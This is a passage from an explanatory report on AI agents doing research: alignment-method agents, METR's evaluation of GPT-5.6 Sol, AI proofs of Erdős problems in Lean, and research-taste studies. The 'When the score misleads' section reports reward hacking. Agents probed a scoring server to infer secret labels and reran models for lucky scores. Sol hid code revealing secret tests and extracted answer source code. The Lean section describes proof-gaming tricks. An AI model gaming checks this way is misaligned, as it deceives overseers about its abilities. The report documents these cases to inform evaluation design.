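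People had set the question and the score, chosen the models and the data, and written code for the existing methods. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. Without these directions, the agents converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower score.

Wen and colleagues let the agents decide how to work, because a fixed sequence of steps had done worse in development. They also preferred agents to evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's. When one bad setting makes a promising idea score poorly, evolutionary search may drop the idea because it uses only the score, whereas an agent can read the training log, correct the setting and try again. The researchers drew these lessons from development runs and did not validate them at full scale.

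The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse on code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method uses the student's own preferences to estimate which of the supervisor's labels are wrong. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much, and the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they asked for the preferences in too simple a way. The result suggests that the agents' ideas may not transfer to production training, but it comes from one attempt with one method.

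*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested transfer much more thoroughly. The study had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

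The researchers chose three to five benchmarks for each failure and measured how much a method closed the gap to a perfect score on each one. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another gets an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark alone.

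For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked with only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, so choosing several varied benchmarks was an important human contribution.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers didn't get to see results and revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also selected from roughly 150 scored methods, so its score probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

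In a fairer experiment, 30 agent runs started from the human ideas and 30 others chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But the second group also relied on human research, because all the agents first read a survey of published methods.

The agents were not especially inventive. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the same published approach. Scores kept rising while the variety of ideas fell slightly. By contrast, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that tried more varied code made larger gains on several machine-learning tasks. Variety may matter less when a known approach already works and the agent only has to refine it.

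Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is more encouraging than the result with Sonnet 4. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score itself, so the result is weaker evidence about other situations than a test on unseen benchmarks would be.

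### When the score misleads

A method can score well and still do damage that the score doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's general abilities, but their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning models passed, although every one scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

An agent can also raise a score without doing the task. In the weak-to-strong study, the scoring server kept the correct labels secret, but some agents worked out a label by changing one answer, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score rose. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak supervisor whose usefulness they were supposed to study.

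Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours. Chen and colleagues used stricter controls, including a monitor that read the agents' code before training. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a better score. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating, although the count of 39 covers only what the monitors caught.

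Cheating can make a system's ability almost impossible to measure, as METR found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate is based on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

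METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate changed enormously with the way METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
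|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out such attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

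METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research and development.

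## Unsolved mathematics, where new answers can be checked

An agent that has to submit a mathematical proof has far fewer ways to cheat, because a computer can check every step. The answers to open problems in mathematics are new but can still be checked, so these problems are a good way to test whether novelty alone makes AI systems fail.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. Epoch AI and OpenAI both use one called Lean.

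The user first writes the claim in Lean's formal language. For instance, "there are infinitely many primes" can become "for every whole number n, there is a prime p at least as large as n". The user then writes the proof. In Euclid's proof, p is the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If p were smaller than n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, so it would divide 1, which is impossible. In Lean, each step must follow from an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem, many of which are in a shared library called Mathlib. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails.

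An agent might still try to prove an easier statement that looks the same, change a definition so that the claim becomes trivial, or assume the claim as an axiom. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a checker, Comparator, that blocks these tricks. It requires the statement and every definition behind it to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again in isolation. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Lean surely contains bugs, but they should very rarely let a false proof through.

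Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. Confirming the match can be difficult. One problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 741, involves the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that it contains. For some sets, this share keeps fluctuating as you count higher, so mathematicians distinguish between upper and lower density. An AI agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. The same agent settled nine formal statements, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously resolved.

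Writing a proof in Lean can also take an enormous amount of work. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved Erdős's unit-distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. A model may find a correct argument and still fail a test that requires a formal proof.

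### Sixty-eight open problems

By mid-2026, AI systems had solved several open problems, but outsiders couldn't tell how often the systems succeeded. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures. Announcements also often omit the cost and the amount of human guidance, and it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

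FrontierMath Erdős is Epoch AI's attempt at a controlled test. Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, some central to whole fields and others obscure. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026. He took only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Models had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no human help. They had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

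A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra also solved problem 1 in the same run, but the solution cost $405, so Epoch AI didn't count it.

Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies, but {1, 2, 3} doesn't, because 1 + 2 = 3. The question is how small the largest number in such a set can be. Starting at 1 and doubling gives a set of n numbers whose largest is half of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had found sets that reduced this to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number, as a fraction of 2ⁿ, could never fall below some fixed positive limit. Astra disproved this by showing that suitable large sets can make the fraction as small as one likes.

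Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

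Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at these five problems, but in none of 172 attempts at 56 others. Two to five attempts per problem are too few to rule out a small chance of success on any one of the 56. But if the chance had been 2% on every attempt, all 172 would have failed only about 3% of the time, so Astra's chance was probably lower than that.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run alone cost about $10,000 per solved problem, which Adamczewski and Bloom think may be modest for an important result.

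These figures were soon out of date. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many from a single OpenAI release. The original test measured five models at a fixed price, and its low scores didn't establish a lasting limit on what AI could do.

### Unpublished lemmas

The problems in Bloom's set are harder than most of what mathematicians do day to day. The First Proof project tested AI systems on smaller questions. In February 2026, its organisers posted ten lemmas, minor theorems that help to prove a larger one. According to *First Proof* (2026), the organisers came across the lemmas in their own research and had proved each one in about five pages or less, but had not put the proofs online. Many were too minor to publish on their own.

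AI companies and the public had a week to try the ten problems. AI systems collectively solved at least six, according to Harvard FAS, but the round had no formal grading. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the systems worked with varying levels of autonomy.

The second round was stricter. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and 30 expert referees graded the 39 resulting proofs in a double-blind process modelled on journal review. Two or three referees read each proof, which was written in ordinary mathematical prose, and assessed its novelty, clarity and citations as well as its correctness. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This is good evidence that AI systems can write new proofs that satisfy experts, and not only proofs that pass a kernel's checks. Adamczewski and Bloom caution, though, that the grades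 are subjective and that experts must repeat the grading for every new system.

In both rounds, people had already worked out which lemmas were worth proving. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. An AI system can still help someone who has a lemma to prove. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Some of the increase may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose AI use.

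### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. Mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal AI system that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, together with a Lean version. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising it took another 17. The example is a vortex that tightens and speeds up in a fluid subject to a smooth external force. OpenAI says this proves two of the statements in the Clay Institute's formulation of the problem. The proof doesn't settle whether solutions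 can break down without such a force.

Soon after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. In mid-October, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* still called the proof a proposed solution. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof and its formal statement matches the Clay Institute's, the reasoning is unlikely to contain an error.

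Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show where its ideas came from. OpenAI says it began work after hearing rumours that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had solved a related problem. Their result was about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI has recognised their priority on it. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company denies all allegations about the origins of its own proof. Even by OpenAI's account, the rumour gave people a reason to think it was a good time to put 10,000 agents on the problem.

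### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published a much larger set of results on 6 October 2026. It had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and it released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most came from one fixed procedure, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in theoretical computer science.

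OpenAI's disclosure of how many problems it tried partly answers Tao's complaint. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough estimate of the model's success rate, about 9%. The estimate is rough because a group may answer more than one problem, and some of the results may be wrong. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also notes that OpenAI published only results it judged significant.

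The release included Lean versions of many proofs, but not all. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects people will find more errors. A complete Lean proof can't contain this kind of error, so the unformalised results are considerably less certain.

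Some mathematicians praised the release as a major breakthrough, while others objected that OpenAI had left them to check hundreds of papers at once. The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with the company. An independent panel that OpenAI had consulted about the release did not endorse the results.

Mint also reports doubts about whether the proofs are clear enough to understand and build on. Passing a formal check doesn't make a proof useful to other people, so judging its usefulness is difficult in much the same way as judging whether code is readable.

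### How new the answers are

A solution to an open problem may only combine known techniques, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that experts can take a long time to tell what is original. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known methods. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by Astra, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used recent ideas from the literature without proper credit.

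The unit-distance result is a better candidate for a new approach. The standard construction arranged the points in a square grid. OpenAI's model built a lattice in a higher-dimensional space and mapped it onto the plane, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and one of them, Will Sawin, has already improved on the construction.

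Selective reporting can make such successes look more common than they are. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems Astra had failed to solve before the company announced its ten results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge of Anthropic said that Claude Fable reproduced about half of those results within 24 hours. Yet neither version of Fable that Epoch AI tested solved any of Bloom's 68 problems. The conditions differed, so the comparison is loose, but selection could explain much of the gap, because OpenAI chose its ten results after its model had solved the problems, whereas Bloom chose his problems while they were all open.

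Even with these reservations, the results are strong evidence against the view that AI systems fail whenever a problem is new. They are weaker evidence about how models handle unfamiliar kinds of work. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, argues that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless synthetic practice, which cancer research and most real-world decisions lack. A model can therefore be well practiced at searching for proofs even when the theorem it proves is new.

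### From proofs to experiments

Mathematics and empirical research both involve long searches, many dead ends and a large literature. The recent progress applies directly to AI research that is itself mathematical, such as proving that an algorithm always finishes within a certain time.

A proof covers every case its theorem describes. Most AI research relies on experiments, which can't give the same certainty because they cover only the cases someone tried. One of the agents' methods for having a weak model supervise a stronger one worked well on small models but brought no clear gain on a production model. A proof checker could not have revealed this in advance, because the result depended on how real models behave.

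Experiments also give much less precise feedback than Lean proofs. An agent can find out immediately which step of a Lean proof failed, but an experiment may fail because of a bad idea, a bug, a poor setting or bad luck, and the agent has to work out which before it can decide whether to continue. A bug, a poor setting or chance can also make an experiment appear to succeed.

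## Choosing questions and judging which ideas will work

Experiments are slow and their results can be hard to interpret, so it matters which ones a researcher runs. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with highly capable models, now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue. It still considers research taste a human strength, including knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

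### Taste as prediction

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 ideas for experiments and enough computing power to run 40. The researcher can only find out whether an idea works by running the experiment, so they have to choose the 40 by estimating each idea's chances. If pᵢ is the true probability that idea i works, the expected number of successes is the sum of pᵢ over the 40 chosen ideas. In this simplified picture, good taste means choosing ideas that make this sum large.

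If Ana and Ben each run 40 experiments with equal speed and skill, but Ana's ideas work 20% of the time and Ben's 5%, Ana can expect eight successes and Ben two. Ben would need 160 experiments to match her, and he has fewer successes to learn from. In any ten experiments, he has a 60% chance of no success, compared with 11% for Ana.

This count weights every success equally, but one breakthrough can be worth more than dozens of small improvements. Someone who picks only safe ideas can have a high success rate and never discover anything important.

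Taste also includes choosing the problem, which most experiments on AI systems leave to people.

### Ideas on paper and in practice

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 natural language processing researchers to each propose a new way of prompting language models. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 experts rated them without knowing who or what had written them. The experts rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the researchers' and slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to establish the difference in feasibility.

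The agent generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but removing near-duplicates left only about 5% of them, or roughly 200. The agent ranked these by comparing them in pairs. When Si and colleagues tried the same method on past conference submissions, it picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71% of the time. But when one of the researchers chose 49 of the agent's ideas by hand, only 17 were among the agent's top choices. Models may also undervalue novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with expert reviews, model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

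For a follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 experts to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The experts received their ideas at random within topics they preferred and didn't know the source. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Other experts then reviewed the finished work, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, out of 10, were:

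| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, but it is less certain that the AI ideas ended up worse. When each idea is counted once, the final differences are not statistically significant. Most become significant when all 181 reviews are counted separately, but several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about how good AI ideas are in general.

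Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI ideas were also impractical. Six called for human evaluators, but the experts used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusion.

The reviewers also predicted results poorly, as their scores for an idea on paper mostly correlated only weakly with the finished project's scores. Among AI ideas, those rated more exciting on paper tended to be rated less exciting once the project was finished. The study is evidence that a 2024 model wrote attractive but often ineffective ideas, and that experts had trouble telling which ones were ineffective. It covers only prompting methods, which need few resources to test, and much stronger models have appeared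 since.

### Learning from results

If a model's ideas look better than they are, one remedy is to show it which ones worked. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model proposes ideas, a model writes the code, and a cluster of GPUs runs the experiments. People chose two problems with clear scores: training a small language model faster, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, and improving on GRPO for teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model mathematics.

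The researchers first used evolutionary search. In each round after the first, they gave the model earlier ideas with their results and required it to propose variations on the successful ones as well as new ideas. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The search also cut training time on the other problem from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

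In a comparison using GPT-5, the model found better ideas when it searched with feedback from earlier results than when it generated the same number of ideas without seeing any results. Some proposals closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models had no search tool. But the winning idea in mathematics was a simplified version of GRPO with carefully tuned settings. Si and colleagues also didn't test whether any of the gains would carry over to larger models.

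Evolutionary search leaves the model unchanged, so the researchers also tried to improve a model's judgement with reinforcement learning, using each idea's experimental result as the reward. On the mathematics problem, the ideas' average score rose from 25% to 34%, but the best idea in each round didn't improve.

The model had learned to favour simple ideas, because complicated ones were harder to implement and received no reward if the code failed. On the speedrun problem, 51 of its 128 ideas in the first round were one of two simple changes, one of which was averaging several saved versions of the model. By the end, 119 of 128 were. Ben could also raise his success rate by choosing simple ideas, without finding anything important.

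This resembles the loss of variety other researchers have found when training models on mathematics and code. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reports the same experiment, describes it as a sign of "fundamental challenges in learning to generate research ideas". That may be too pessimistic. Si and colleagues trained one 30-billion-parameter model with a standard method, and they suggest that rewards for exploration or a better coding agent might help. Their early attempts to fix the problem, including a penalty for similar ideas, showed no clear gains.

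### Forecasting which idea will win

Carrying out an idea can take weeks, so a model that could predict the result would be useful even if it were often wrong. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models a research goal and descriptions of two methods, and asked which method would do better on more benchmarks. The correct answers came from published papers. At least one method in each test pair was newer than the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, so the result of the comparison couldn't have been in that data.

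GPT-4.1 initially judged about half the pairs of ideas correctly, even with a tool that found related papers. After the researchers trained it only on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it judged 77% of 1,585 new pairs correctly. When they also trained it on its own written reasoning, its accuracy was only 48%.

The researchers compared the trained model with 25 NLP experts on 45 pairs. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority choice was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the model. The best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, would together have scored 60%. The sample was small, and the model got only seven more pairs right than the majority and two more than the best experts. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, far less than they would spend choosing a project.

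The model then made predictions about unpublished projects from the study in which experts carried out ideas from humans and AI. It got 21 of 33 comparisons right. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the skill extends to unpublished ideas.

Later work obtained a similar result with a much smaller model. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to predict which of two NLP ideas would do better. It scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Models saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the right idea both times, so random answers would score 25%. Wen and colleagues used the same rule for models, so an untrained model's score of about 50% was better than chance.

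Outside NLP, in areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the small model scored 46%, about the same as GPT-5. The researchers built that test differently and didn't sort the pairs by difficulty, so the new subject matter may not explain the whole drop. Another version of their model scored 67% on the pairs Wen and colleagues collected. But it sometimes justified a choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

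In a similar test from neuroscience, models had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results. Wen and colleagues consider this much easier than comparing two separately written ideas, since even a small trained model scored over 80%.

Forecasts of this quality could help Ben. If 5% of his ideas work, exactly one idea works in 9.5% of random pairs, and both work in 0.25%. Suppose a forecaster picks the right idea in 77% of the pairs where only one works. Running only the forecaster's choices would raise his success rate to:

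0.0025 + 0.095 × 0.77 ≈ 7.6%

A second round among the winners would raise it to about 11% if the forecaster stayed just as accurate. However, Mule and colleagues haven't yet tested how much such filtering helps in practice. Published papers also leave out many failures, so a model trained on them may be worse at judging unpromising ideas, which it would mostly have to reject.

### The next step in an investigation

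Taste also matters during a project, when a researcher decides what to try next. Anthropic tested this with records of its researchers using Claude on open-ended problems between January and March 2026, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It identified 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track.

Various Claude models saw the work in a session only up to the point where the human chose the next step, and proposed a next step of their own. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than the human's choice. The judge rated the proposal better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

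Anthropic chose these moments because the human's decision had been weak, so the figures don't show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic also tested 127 moments at which the human had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' proposals at only about 20% of them. A model that won 64% of the time at detours and 20% elsewhere would win half of all decisions only if about two-thirds of them were detours.

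Knowing the ending helped the judge recognise a detour, but it didn't show what would have happened if the researcher had followed the model's suggestion. A Claude judge might also be biased towards the kinds of steps that Claude proposes. The 20% result shows that it didn't favour the models every time, but a smaller bias is still possible.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both come from the same moments. It is about 17 more wins in 129 comparisons, which Anthropic reasonably calls an "early signal". The test also measures only the choice of a next step, which is easier than running a whole project. Garikaparthi and colleagues list overconfidence in weak hypotheses among their agents' failures, and agents in the shadow evaluations dropped their best hypotheses.

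### The enzyme dispute

A recent case from biology depended on noticing which of many leads was worth following. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were next to a gene for the enzyme and a gene for an unknown protein. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Scientists already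 knew of the enzyme itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic credits Claude with recognising the repeats and the extra protein.

A University of Copenhagen scientist disputed that Claude had made the discovery independently. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times.

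The public accounts don't establish whether the Copenhagen findings reached the agents. If they did, the agents' choice of lead is poor evidence of research taste. Otherwise, the agents picked out something that specialists had independently considered worth studying, which would be impressive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

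The discovery's value is still unknown, even if Claude made it unaided, because nobody knows what the system does and other scientists have not yet reviewed the results. As in mathematics, one announced success doesn't show how often the agents' choices turn out well.

### Can models learn taste?

Anthropic suggests that AI systems may lack research taste only for a time, as they once lacked the ability to explain jokes. The next-step results fit this view, and so does the large improvement in forecasting after training on a few thousand published outcomes. Such outcomes let a model learn from experiments that other people have already run.

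The opposing view is that research taste depends on feedback too slow and sparse to train on. Experts took about 4,400 hours to carry out 43 prompting ideas. Testing about 8,700 ideas in the reinforcement learning run on the speedrun problem could take up to 29,000 GPU-hours, even though each experiment trained a tiny model for 25 minutes. An idea for a frontier model may need weeks on a large cluster, and it may take years to learn whether a new line of research is worthwhile, so nobody can collect thousands of such results quickly. Rubrics can grade a plan without an experiment, but they depend on the judgement of whoever writes them.

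Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose problems. Much depends on whether models can apply what they learn from cheap, quick experiments to expensive, slow ones. The forecasting models did well on a second collection of AI ideas, but the small model lost its lead over GPT-5 outside NLP. The reinforcement learning experiment is more discouraging, because the model learned to favour easy ideas even with plentiful feedback.

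People also have to develop taste from sparse feedback, and they aren't always good at it. The experts in the forecasting study did about as well as chance, so a model could help choose between experiments long before it could choose research problems as well as the best scientists.

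## Carrying an open-ended project from question to paper

A researcher who has chosen a promising idea still has to test it properly, notice if it is failing and decide what to try instead. Evaluating how well agents do this requires giving them a whole project and judging the result without a verifier.

Some developers have relied on peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a conference accepts it. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But reviewers have little time, and their decisions vary a lot. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report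 only the successes.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents attempted the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the attempts as if they were conference submissions. The agents couldn't have looked up the answers or learned them in training, and the graders had already spent months on the questions.

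### Two questions and six days

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" (its stable patterns of behaviour) into separate traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's parameters. It came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute.

The second question, from a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto, was about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. TabPFN reads rows with known labels, such as patients with known diagnoses, and predicts the labels of new rows without retraining. Its accuracy can fall unnoticed if the new rows differ from the labeled ones. The task was to design a detector that raises an alarm when a shift in the data makes TabPFN materially less accurate, but not when the shift is harmless, like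 a change of units. The detector can't check predictions against the correct labels, because those often arrive late or never. The method also had to use a distinctive property of this type of model.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had five days, later extended to six, as well as $3,000 in API credit for its own model use, GPU time for experiments, a virtual machine and full web access. It could check its remaining time and money at any point and delegate work to subagents. One subagent acted as a referee, seeing only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents also had three outside AI reviewing tools.

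In pilot runs, agents settled on an approach too early. Kirgis and colleagues therefore told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, though a subagent could end this period early if it judged that they had explored enough. The papers' authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. During the runs, people repaired a fault in OpenClaw, extended the deadline and asked the agents to rewrite drafts that were almost impossible to follow.

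### The detector project

The agent began by testing its most ambitious ideas on data with artificial shifts. These ideas used signals from inside TabPFN, such as how much attention the model gave each labelled row. Within 14 hours, the agent had considered and rejected six approaches. More than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, but it never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it decided to write a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist.

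The agent handled practical problems well. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. It then sent its first draft to the AI reviewers and went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject". At one point, an experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the negative result, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

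The agent declared the project finished with three and a half hours left. When about an hour remained, Kirgis and colleagues gave it another 24 hours. It submitted its final draft two hours before the new deadline, after one more "Weak Reject" from its own referee. It had spent about $1,235 (R&D World, *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*) and had 59% of its API budget left.

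The final paper made three main claims. The first was that a detector can't pick up a change in how rows relate to their labels if the rows themselves look the same as before, which is true almost by definition because the detector isn't given the new labels. The second was that signals from inside TabPFN give no advantage over methods that work with any model. The third was that one of these general methods beat two established detectors on artificial shifts.

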